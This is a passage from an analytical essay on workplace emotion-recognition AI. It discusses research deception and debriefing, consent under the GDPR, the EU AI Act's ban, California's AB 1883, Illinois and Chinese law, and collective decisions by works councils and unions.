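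The writer Gina Perry, however, later went through Milgram's archive and found that many of his participants had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake. People may also say they are glad because they don't want to admit that someone fooled them for nothing. And none of these participants depended on the experimenter for a living, so the results are weak evidence of how an employee would feel on learning that her company had helped to deceive her.

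### The case for telling workers later

Researchers have a good argument for delaying disclosure, because people act differently when they know someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured this in a Toronto hospital, using electronic sensors that counted how often staff used hand-hygiene dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when they could see an auditor nearby. A study based only on what the auditors saw would have badly overestimated how often staff normally cleaned their hands.

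People can probably disguise their emotions for a short time even more easily than their hand-washing habits. If workers put on a pleasant face for the software, a study could wrongly find that a new shift pattern doesn't make them miserable, and the company would keep the shifts. So openness has drawbacks, and some of them may affect the workers themselves.

Still, the Belmont Report distinguishes studies that disclosure would invalidate from studies in which it would only inconvenience the researcher. Many workplace studies belong in the second group. Researchers can tell staff about the cameras but not the hypothesis, so that staff don't know which change in mood the researchers are looking for. They can also discard the first few weeks of data, since few people can keep up a performance all day for a month. Neither method is perfect, and the second may fail if a worker believes that her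 job is at stake. But researchers should have to show that these methods are inadequate before asking to keep the recording itself secret.

CIOMS does not allow researchers who use deception to hide anything that would cause a reasonable person to refuse, and secret emotion recognition would struggle to meet that standard. Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition at work, so many reasonable people would presumably refuse if they were told about the software. A researcher's case for secrecy therefore gets weaker the more strongly she expects that disclosure would leave her with few participants.

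### What a debriefing can repair at work

Missing information is the easiest flaw in consent to repair. A researcher can tell the worker what the software recorded, what it inferred, how often it was wrong and who received the results. A worker who thought the study was about posture can learn that it was about stress. She can also regain some control over the research copy of her data if the debriefing comes before anyone publishes it or trains a model on it.

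A debriefing has to reach the people who were studied. *WELD* lists a debriefing among its safeguards, but it covers 30 months, and 20 of the 38 people in it had left the company by the end. A meeting in the office on the last day would have missed more than half of them. Researchers running long studies need to debrief participants at intervals and again when they leave.

A debriefing can't remove the pressure under which an employee signed. If she joined because she feared for her job, she already knew that, and learning more about the study would not have changed her mind. An offer to delete her data may repeat the original problem, because her employer may notice if she withdraws, just as it might have noticed if she had refused to join.

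Choosing whether to withdraw after the debriefing is in some ways worse than choosing whether to take part. The office worker on $60,000 valued the privacy she would lose at $500. Suppose $400 of that was for keeping her scores from her manager, who has now seen them. Withdrawing from the research would protect only the remaining $100, so a one in 600 risk of losing her job ($100 ÷ $60,000) is enough to keep her from asking. Researchers should therefore find little reassurance in the fact that hardly anyone withdrew after the debriefing.

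The manager's impression of her is even harder to undo. He may delete the chart and still think of her as the angry one, much as the observers in the experiment by Ross and colleagues kept their impressions after hearing the truth. Researchers owe their participants a debriefing, but he probably wasn't a participant, so he may never hear how unreliable the chart was. They should explain this to him too, but they can't check whether he has changed his mind. If he has already used her scores in an appraisal, the researchers can't change it.

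Finally, a worker who is afraid to refuse will often be afraid to complain. *WELD* records no complaints during the study or after it, which might mean either that nobody minded or that those who did kept quiet. If eight of the 38 staff resented the filming, and each had only a 5% chance of saying so to someone connected with their employer, the chance of hearing no complaints would be 0.95 to the power of 8, or about 66%.

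## When does the law disregard an employee's consent?

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work even if the employee consents. European data-protection law gives consent little weight because it presumes that the power imbalance between employer and employee makes consent invalid. In Illinois, an employee's signed consent can make the practice lawful.

The differences are easiest to see in the case of the office worker with the stress app.

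| Law | What her ticked box does |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Usually too little, because her employer must show that she could freely refuse |
| EU AI Act | Nothing, because her employer may not use the app at all |
| California's AB 1883, from January 2027 | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Permits the face scan, even if she had to sign to keep her job |
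| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Can permit the scan, though her employer may argue that it doesn't need her consent |

### Consent under European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of the six it recognises. Consent must be "freely given", and the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, must be able to prove that it was. Under recital 42, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read the law, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under recital 43, a controller shouldn't rely on consent where there is a "clear imbalance" between itself and the person.

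Recital 43 gives public authorities as its example and doesn't mention employers, although the European Commission's 2012 draft did. The presumption against employees' consent therefore owes a lot to the regulators who interpret the law. In Opinion 2/2017, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection regulators, wrote that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), agreed in Guidelines 05/2020. The board thought employees were unlikely to feel free to refuse camera monitoring, for example, and concluded that consent can't be the basis for most data processing at work.

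The Working Party also discussed two products close to emotion recognition. It thought an employer that gives its staff fitness trackers may not monitor their health data, even if they consent and an outside company gives the employer only aggregated figures. It also thought that using software to monitor workers' facial expressions was disproportionate and generally unlawful, more than seven years before the AI Act's ban.

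Both bodies accept consent in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. The EDPB's example is a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent, and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. Consent works in this case because a manager learns very little about employees from their refusal to be filmed. Refusing emotion monitoring can look suspicious, so an employer that wanted to rely on this exception for it would at least have to hide refusals from managers.

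German law accepts an employee's consent more readily. Her consent may count as free if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and her employer want the same thing. An extra day off for agreeing would therefore help the employer argue that her consent was free, even though she would have more to lose by refusing.

Recital 43 concerns an imbalance between the person consenting and the controller, so it doesn't quite fit outside research that a university alone controls, because the university has no power over the company's staff. The Declaration of Helsinki has the same gap. But the consent must still be free in the sense of recital 42, and a worker who fears her manager's reaction can suffer a detriment no matter who designed the study.

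### What replaces consent: the Budapest Bank case

An employer that can't rely on consent may still try another legal basis, usually "legitimate interests". Under this basis, the employer is the first to weigh its own reasons for using the data against the interests of its employees.

Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of customer-service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, and to rank the customers it should ring back. The bank said it had a legitimate interest in keeping customers and running its call centre efficiently. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority fined it 250 million forints (roughly €650,000).

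The calls also contained the voices of the bank's agents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Hungarian regulator wanted the bank's interests weighed separately against those of employees, taking their subordinate position into account. This seems right even apart from the imbalance of power, because an agent who takes 40 calls a day for 220 days a year would have her voice analysed 8,800 times, while a typical customer might ring twice. A bank that weighs its interests only against its customers' will badly underestimate how much it monitors its staff.

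The regulator ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It did so without classifying the voice data as biometric data under the GDPR, a category with stricter rules that covers only data used to identify someone uniquely. Software can measure anger in a voice without identifying the speaker. The regulator relied instead on the GDPR's general principles, which apply equally to software that analyses chat messages.

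This approach relies on somebody checking the employer's balancing test. An employer can write a test that favours itself and begin monitoring the next day, and its staff may never see it.

### The AI Act's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has barred companies from selling, supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article has no exception for consent. This was probably deliberate, because EU lawmakers included one in a later amendment to the Act. The 2026 amendment bans AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation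 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of tools intended for such images are expected to have a reliable way of collecting and proving consent.

The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't include the workplace ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* traces it to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Recital 44 of the final Act justifies the ban on the grounds that the software is unreliable and that the power imbalance at work could lead to unfair treatment.

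The ban covers less than its wording suggests. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that relies on it, and the Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the ban includes inferring emotions from keystrokes, since typing rhythm is a bodily characteristic. An employer therefore may not infer that an employee is angry from how hard she hits the keys. But the words she types are not a bodily characteristic, so if the employer infers her anger by running her messages through a language model, only the GDPR and national law restrict it.

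Other limits depend on what counts as an emotion. The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, so the MetLife tool that shows a coffee cup to an agent who sounds tired might be lawful in Europe, while a version that detected irritation would not be. Software may also detect an obvious expression, such as a smile, as long as it infers nothing from it. Wolters Kluwer notes that developers could exploit this by selling an emotion detector as a smile detector. The Future of Privacy Forum points to another possible gap, because the definition of emotion recognition includes inferring people's "intentions" but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that she will resign might therefore fall outside the ban, though the guidelines favour a broad reading.

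### Burnout, safety and training

The Commission's guidelines exclude stress apps for office workers from the medical exception. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the exception doesn't cover general wellbeing, so a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that therapeutic uses should involve only approved medical devices. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to catch thieves or prevent fraud.

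The safety exception could still matter in dangerous jobs. Wolters Kluwer suggests that it might allow a construction or transport company to measure stress and attention to prevent accidents. The company would have to consider whether something less intrusive, such as shorter shifts, would work as well, and it couldn't reuse the readings to judge performance. A driver's consent makes no difference, because the exception depends on why the employer wants the data and whether it needs them.

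According to HRD, the guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its agents if nobody in HR sees the results and they can't affect appraisals or promotion. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention training, so a court might not accept this. But the allowance addresses the worker's actual fear, because it depends on whether the results can reach anyone who decides her future rather than on whether she agreed.

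*Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the guidelines are non-binding and that the ban is to be assessed case by case. So an employer can't safely treat every example in the guidelines as settled law.

### Does the research exemption cover a live workplace study?

The AI Act has two exemptions for research, but a study that uses emotion recognition on people while they work does not clearly fall under either.

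Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. A university team would have a good claim to this exemption if it wrote its own software, installed it in an office for six months to study how moods spread, and gave the employer only the published paper.

Small changes would weaken the claim. If the team buys a commercial emotion detector, the software was not developed solely for research. Under Recital 25 (as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu), other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them. Most teams would rather buy a detector than build one, so many studies probably would not qualify. If the employer also receives a dashboard, research is no longer the sole purpose. The company behind *WELD* told its staff that it might use their data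 for internal management as well as research. If it had run the same system in Europe, that notice would have been strong evidence against such a claim.

A court would probably resist the argument that Article 2(6), because it covers a system's output, lets a university pass the scores on to the employer. On that reading, any employer could avoid the ban by having a professor operate the camera.

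Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity "regarding AI systems" before they go on the market or into service. This covers engineers improving an emotion detector in a laboratory. It expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and a working office is hard to describe as a laboratory. The exemption also fits badly when researchers use the software to find out whether a new shift pattern makes people unhappy, because they are then studying the workers rather than the AI system. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but that procedure doesn't override the Article 5 bans.

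The history of the ban leaves unclear whether it covers research. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted a general ban on emotion recognition with exceptions for health and research. Lawmakers put medical and safety exceptions into Article 5(1)(f) but no research exception. They may have rejected the idea or thought Article 2(6) already dealt with it.

Researchers who don't need live readings could more easily develop a detector in the laboratory on old recordings, or ask workers to write down how they feel, which involves no AI. The GDPR would apply to the personal data in either case. Ethics committee approval doesn't change any of this, because it can't turn a commercial detector into one built for research.

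### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 5(1)(f), which contains the workplace ban on emotion recognition. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by an information site, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. They did delay the Act's duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban generally counts as high-risk, so an employer that uses it under the safety exception has longer before those duties apply.

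*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the new ban on intimate images as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the rest of Article 5. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million.

Enforcement seems to have been slow. In spring 2026 the trade site UC Today, in *EU AI Act Shock*, named the Irish Workplace Relations Commission and the French data-protection authority as enforcers of the workplace ban and reported that people were filing complaints. It expected the first major case later that year and complained that vendors were still selling the technology. The maximum fine does not deter employers who expect no enforcement, so it is too early to judge whether the ban has changed what employers do.

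### California's AB 1883

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. From January 2027, it bars employers in the state from using workplace surveillance tools with AI on their employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or for collecting data from employees' brains and nerves. The full text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), has no exception for consent.

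The statute doesn't specify a start date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the next year unless they specify otherwise, according to the law-firm alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027.

The Californian ban is broader than the European one because it isn't limited to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. The statute defines a workplace surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than by a person's direct observation, so software that scans Slack messages for angry employees should fall under it. But the Californian ban protects fewer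 people. The final version covers only employees, whereas an earlier one also covered independent contractors. Job applicants don't appear to count either, while in Europe the guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too.

The safety clause is the least clear part. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions for safety reasons, or only that ordinary safety tools, such as cameras that infer no emotions, remain legal. Barnes & Thornburg's summary fits the second reading.

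The bill's history supports reading the safety exemption to cover tools that infer emotions. In April 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), the bill allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotional state. Lawmakers later removed that condition. An exemption limited to tools that don't infer emotions would also have no effect, since the ban never applied to them. But under the broader reading, an employer could describe a stress detector as a way of preventing workplace violence, and the statute doesn't define safety or make the exemption depend on whether a milder measure would work. A separate exemption covers tools that an employer reasonably needs to comply with federal requirements for aircraft, defence, space or national-security work.

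### Who can enforce it, and what a violation costs

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and go to court, and public prosecutors can sue, but employees mostly cannot. Later versions of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), drop an employee's right to bring a civil action. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* places that change at the Senate Appropriations Committee. The California Farm Bureau still told its members in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that employees could sue. The confusion is understandable, because one remaining clause says that an employee "may recover" a penalty. Employees might also be able to sue under a separate Californian law that lets workers seek some labour-code penalties on the state's behalf.

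Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500, but the statute doesn't specify how to count violations. For a company that monitors 100 employees, one violation per person would cost at most $50,000. If each working day counted as a separate violation for each person, the maximum would be $12.5 million for a 250-day year. Courts can also order an employer to stop the violations and can award punitive damages and legal fees.

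On the lower count, the penalty is a weak deterrent. If an employer thinks there is a 5% chance that the Labor Commissioner will ever act, its expected penalty is $25 per worker, far less than the $500 at which the office worker valued her privacy. Also, an employee who can't easily sue has to complain to an official instead, which she may be afraid to do.

### Research on employees in California

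AB 1883 has no exemption for research, and it names the University of California as an employer. Once it takes effect, a psychologist at the university who runs emotion recognition software on its librarians would probably break the law, even if the librarians volunteered and an ethics board approved the study. The same should apply to private universities, since they are employers too.

The problem might extend beyond studies of work. Suppose the psychologist invites the public to her laboratory to watch sad films while software analyses their faces, and one of the volunteers is an accountant at her university. Under a literal reading of the law, the university is using AI to infer an employee's emotional state with a device that collects data on her behaviour. The phrase "workplace surveillance tool" suggests that lawmakers did not mean to cover such studies, and a court might well agree.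 Until one does, a cautious university could exclude its own staff from them, including the many graduate students it employs as teaching assistants.

The ban applies to employers, and a university studying another company's staff isn't their employer if it has no control over their pay, hours or conditions. But if the company hosts the cameras and receives the results, the company is very likely using the tool itself. The legal risk is much lower if the researchers recruit people outside work and the company receives nothing.

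The law doesn't seem to stop a worker from buying a stress tracker and using it herself. It would probably stop her employer from supplying the same tracker as a service, even if no manager could see the readings, because the statute doesn't distinguish based on who can see them.

### Illinois and China: when a signature is enough, or unnecessary

Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, an employer may tell a worker to consent or leave, and her consent is still valid. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, it must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. In employment, the Act defines a written release to include "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment".

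The release isn't voluntary consent, and the Act treats it as a term of the job, closer to what Kipnis calls a contract than to permission. The worker does get an honest notice, which most of the monitored workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed seem not to have had. She can also sue if her employer never asked for a release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, though a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover for repeated scans. A worker whose employer scanned her face in secret may thus have a better remedy in Illinois than in California, but one who signed because she couldn't afford to lose her job has no claim under the Act for lack of consent.

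The Act's coverage of emotion recognition is also uncertain. Software that maps landmarks on a face arguably scans its geometry, but the Act doesn't list pitch or heart rate. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in a case against Meta that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. Public universities are largely exempt too, because the Act excludes state and local government agencies.

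Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets employers process personal information without consent when they need it for human-resources management under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. When an organisation relies on consent instead, that consent must be voluntary and informed, and processing sensitive information such as biometric data requires a separate consent.

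An employer could argue that emotion monitoring is necessary to manage its staff. This would be hard to show, since companies managed staff for a long time without scoring faces. If the argument succeeds, though, the employer never needed the worker's consent, even if it asked and she refused. A university that wants the data can't rely on the company's need to manage its staff. It would need its own legal basis, or data so thoroughly anonymised that the law no longer applies. A dataset that links each person's readings under a code would have trouble meeting that standard.

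### Should the law ban it?

Supporters of a ban on emotion recognition usually give two reasons, and they don't always notice how different these are. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues both that the science is poor and that people in power use the software to control employees and students. A ban based only on poor science should lapse once the software becomes accurate, but accurate software would make the problem of power worse, because an employer could then learn what its staff really feel.

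The power argument also explains why an employee's consent doesn't justify the practice. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1883 begins by presuming that privacy "should not be a commodity" that people must exchange for a job. The bill's union sponsors cited call centres at MetLife and Humana, where supervisors received reports on which agents the emotion software had corrected most often. A ban with no exception for consent also means that no employee looks suspicious for refusing.

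A ban is also easier to apply than the GDPR's test, because a regulator mostly has to find out what the software does. Applying the GDPR's test properly means finding out whether each worker could have refused without suffering for it. The European ban loses part of this advantage because it draws fine distinctions between stress and fatigue, or between a smile and happiness.

TechNet, the California Grocers Association and other employers' groups in California objected that a ban would catch useful tools, such as systems that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, and inappropriate behaviour toward customers. Local governments worried about ordinary cameras and messaging software. These objections were stronger against the April version, which also restricted gait analysis and facial recognition. The final law lets an employer detect a shout as long as the software doesn't infer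 that the person is angry. For the same reason, the Farm Bureau's complaint that the law severely restrains productivity monitoring and site-access tools seems overstated. Most of these tools can work without inferring an emotion. For one that can't, such as a detector of dangerous stress in drivers, the employer has to rely on the unclear safety clause.

The loss to workers willing to be monitored is harder to dismiss. Those who hope monitoring will help their health could buy their own trackers, but some cannot afford them.

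Whether a ban does more good than harm depends on how many people would otherwise consent out of fear. Suppose that in a company of 100 staff, 30 want a stress chart that is worth $200 a year to each of them. Another 40 would consent only because they were afraid to refuse, and each would lose privacy worth $500 a year. A ban costs the first group $6,000 a year and saves the second $20,000. If only 10 people would consent out of fear, the ban saves just $5,000 and does slightly more harm than good. The break-even point is 12 people, but nobody knows how many employees really would consent out of fear.

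The calculation leaves out how employers respond to the laws. A European company barred from analysing employees' faces can analyse their chat messages instead, which the AI Act's ban doesn't cover and which may reveal more. In both Europe and California, an employer can switch to productivity scores, which don't involve emotions but can get someone fired just as easily. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center supports the new Californian laws, but told Merchant that there was "much more to be done" (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

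A ban also treats every workplace alike. Even if 95 of a company's 100 staff want the stress chart and trust the people running it, their employer can't provide it, however carefully the staff would have limited the employer's use of the readings.

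## Can workers decide collectively instead?

When a works council or a union turns down a monitoring plan, the employer doesn't learn which workers would have refused it individually. A group decision can therefore remove much of the risk of refusing. But some workers will be outvoted, and many have nobody to represent them.

### What a group can do that one worker can't

Suppose the manager with the wellbeing app holds a secret ballot of his ten staff, and a single objection is enough to stop the plan. He thinks each of them has a 30% chance of objecting. If the plan fails, he learns only that at least one person objected, so his estimate for any particular worker rises from 30% to about 31%. If each worker had to refuse individually, he could learn who objected. The ballot protects workers less in small groups. In a team of two, a failed plan would raise his estimate for each of them to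 59%.

Members of a works council, a body that employees elect to deal with their employer, have to say no to the manager in person, so the employer knows who refused. But German law forbids employers to penalise them for refusing, and largely protects them from ordinary dismissal during their term and for a year afterwards.

Representatives can also bargain, whereas a tick box only allows yes or no. They can accept voice analysis for training and reject it for appraisals, or insist that the employer delete the scores after a month.

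Workers can also notice patterns collectively. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with empathy-scoring software because of her hoarse voice. One agent can only dispute her own score, but a union that heard from 20 agents with low scores could check how many had hoarse voices or strong accents, and use that to get the scores removed from appraisals.

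### Notice, consultation and co-determination

Workers' representatives can have very different amounts of power, and the main test is what happens when they disagree with the employer.

| Right | What the employer must do | If they still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the representatives in advance | The employer goes ahead |
| Consultation | Explain the plan and consider their views | The employer goes ahead |
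| Duty to bargain | Negotiate in good faith | After a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer |
| Co-determination | Get their agreement | A neutral board or a court decides |
| Veto | Get their approval | The plan is dropped |

Only the last two rights stop an employer from acting alone. The EU's AI Act gives workers' representatives only the right to be informed, along with the affected workers, before an employer uses a high-risk system at work.

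### German works councils

Germany is the best-known example of co-determination. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of its Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as "capable of", so a stress app would count even if no manager planned to look at the scores. The AI Act now bans that app, but the council's right also covers tools outside the ban, such as software that searches chat messages for angry employees.

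In July 2024, the court applied the rule to a clothing retailer that gave its shop staff headsets through which supervisors could listen to everyone's conversations. The retailer recorded nothing and kept no log of who wore which headset, but the court still held that the system needed a works council's agreement. The shop's own council lost the case because the agreement had to come from the company-wide council, so workers may have a say only through representatives they have never met.

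An employer can't necessarily avoid co-determination by letting somebody else run the equipment. In 2004 the same court gave a works council a say over an employer's instruction that staff use a customer's fingerprint scanner. Cameras run by a university for a study might raise the same issue if the employer tells staff to work in front of them. The ruling is less helpful if staff are free to ignore the study.

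If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who can break a tie. The board can impose a compromise, so the council doesn't have a true veto. But the employer has to wait for the decision, and if it goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a court to stop it.

### What a works agreement can authorise

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states make more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements, including agreements with works councils. The rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where employers monitor workers. This raised the question of whether a works agreement could permit something the rest of the GDPR would not.

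The EU Court of Justice answered no in case C-65/23, decided on 19 December 2024. The case concerned a German company's trial of the HR software Workday under a works agreement. Germany has no public register of these agreements, so outsiders often learn their terms only when somebody sues. This one covered ordinary personnel data rather than emotions, but it shows how such an agreement can limit an employer. It allowed the company to send its American parent a fixed list of data, including names, start dates, workplaces, and work phone numbers and email addresses, and barred it from using the software for personnel management, such as appraisals, during the trial.

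The company also sent salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status and tax numbers. An employee who chaired the works council sued for €3,000. The Court of Justice held that a works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's basic requirements, including that the use of the data be necessary. It also held that national courts must check this fully rather than defer to the people who signed the agreement. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 for the data the agreement had not covered.

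An agreement on voice analysis would have to pass the same test. A works council could negotiate who sees a call-centre agent's scores, but its approval wouldn't make the scoring necessary if the employer could train her just as well without scoring her.

A good agreement could borrow the Workday agreement's limits on data, purpose and time. For example, it might let only a trainer see the scores, bar their use in appraisals and discipline, require deletion after 30 days, and give agents a way to challenge a score. It could also expire after a year unless both sides renewed it, so an employer that wanted to continue would have to show the council what the software had achieved.

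### Union bargaining in the United States

American unions usually have a weaker right, the right to bargain. Employers must negotiate over wages, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees private-sector unions, held in 1997 that this includes hidden cameras at work. Emotion scores that could lead to discipline would probably count for the same reason. But after a genuine deadlock the employer can usually go ahead, and the union's main remaining leverage is a strike. The union may also have given up the right to bargain by accepting a broad "management rights" clause in its contract.

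A union contract can make an individual's consent more meaningful. Most American employers can fire people for almost any reason, but union contracts commonly require just cause and let an arbitrator review dismissals. With that protection, an office worker who would otherwise have signed a consent form only to keep her job may be able to refuse.

A 2026 California bill, AB 2656, would have required certain public employers to give a union 45 days' written notice before developing, buying or requiring the use of generative AI. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2656* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 74–2, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He signed the state's ban on emotion recognition at work the same day.

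The veto probably made little difference to emotion monitoring, because the bill covered only generative AI that performs work within the union's job classifications. That would have included a chatbot that answers calls in place of a clerk, but not software that scores the clerk's voice, since scoring voices isn't the clerk's job. The bill also gave unions no new right to bargain or refuse.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2656* (2026) describes the dispute over an earlier version of the bill. The sponsor, an association of police officers, argued that public agencies often choose AI tools without enough input from the staff they affect. Counties and other local governments replied that they already have to negotiate over changes to working conditions, and that the bill could cover harmless tools such as the note-taker in a video-meeting program. They also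 complained about the burden of AB 339, a 2025 law that, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 339*, requires agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before seeking bids or quotes.

Their first argument is fair but incomplete. A right to notice is weak on its own, but workers need it to use their stronger rights, since a union can't demand negotiations over software it hasn't heard of.

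### A field experiment in which one objection was enough

A field experiment from July 2025 provides rare evidence of what happens when any worker can stop a disclosure for everyone. For the study, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to identify blurred pictures with help from an AI system. An HR specialist's ratings influenced who would be invited back at double the pay. For about two-thirds of the workers, the specialist could see both their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

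These workers switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of the pictures, compared with 30.5% among workers whose AI use was hidden, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were willing to do worse work to avoid looking dependent on the AI, even though the person watching was rating their accuracy. Telling some of them that the specialist already knew about their good track record didn't help.

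Almog then told the same workers that public feedback on their profiles would show whether they had used AI more or less than average. The university's ethics committee was concerned that this could harm them, so he asked whether they wanted the information included and explained that one objection would remove it for everyone. About 30% of the 299 people he asked objected, so he left it out.

The rule protected objectors in a way that individual opt-outs would not have. If each worker could have removed only her own information, future clients might have guessed that the profiles without it belonged to heavy AI users. The rule removed it from every profile, so clients could not infer anything about a particular worker from its absence.

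It is less clear how private the objections were. Almog's account of the question doesn't mention any promise to keep them secret from the client, which still had second jobs to offer. The workers did the task separately online, so they had little reason to worry about colleagues watching, but some may have kept quiet for fear that the client would notice their objection. Others may have stayed silent because they expected somebody else among the 299 workers to object. Both possibilities suggest that more than 30% disliked the disclosure.

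On the other hand, Almog had just reminded them that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which probably encouraged objections. The disclosure also covered their use of AI on a half-hour job, so we can't use the 30% to predict how many employees would reject emotion monitoring.

### How many objections should stop a plan?

The experiment provides a convenient number for comparing voting rules. Suppose ten workers vote on a monitoring plan, and each independently has a 30% chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so if any one worker can veto the plan, it will be blocked about 97% of the time.

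| Rule | The plan fails if | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-person veto | 1 or more object | 97% |
| 80% must approve | 3 or more object | 62% |
| Two-thirds must approve | 4 or more object | 35% |
| A majority must approve | 5 or more object | 15% |

The gap widens as the group grows. Among 100 workers, a one-person veto is practically certain to block the plan, the two-thirds rule blocks it about 22% of the time, and a majority almost never does. A one-person veto in a large company is therefore much the same as banning the plan.

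Real colleagues talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent. If all ten copied one respected colleague, who had a 30% chance of objecting, every rule in the table would block the plan 30% of the time.

A rule that only counts votes can't reflect how much each person cares. Suppose six workers would each gain $200 from a monitoring plan, and the other four would each lose $500 worth of privacy. A majority would approve the plan, though it would leave the group $800 worse off. But if nine workers would each gain $200 and one would lose $50, letting that one worker veto the plan would cost the group $1,750.

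The voting rule should depend on whether workers who lose the vote can still avoid being monitored. They can't avoid a camera that films the whole room, which is a good reason to give each worker a veto. For an app on each worker's own laptop, a majority could reasonably decide whether the employer may offer it, as long as workers who don't want it can decline without the manager knowing.

### When representatives don't protect everyone

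Majority rule is most worrying when the software treats a few people worse than the rest. Nine agents with clear voices might accept software that regularly gives a low empathy score to a tenth agent because her voice is hoarse. The vote leaves her worse off than before, because a manager can now tell her that her own colleagues agreed to the scoring.

Colleagues aren't always kinder judges than managers. In the second part of Almog's experiment, returning workers rated other workers' profiles and could earn more by picking those who would be most accurate. They marked people down for using AI even though the ratings were supposed to predict accuracy, and three extra uses of AI lowered a profile's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The raters had just been judged on their own AI use, so workers who have been monitored may be no more sympathetic to a colleague whose scores look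 bad.

Unions may also trade privacy for money. A union that accepts voice scoring in return for a 2% raise may have done what most of its members want, but an agent with depression gives up much more for the same raise.

A more basic problem is that many workers have no representatives. About 10% of American employees belong to a union, and only about 6% of those in the private sector do. Fewer than 10% of eligible German workplaces have a works council, though the workplaces that have one tend to be large and together employ more than a third of private-sector staff. Freelancers like those in Almog's experiment usually have neither a union nor a works council.

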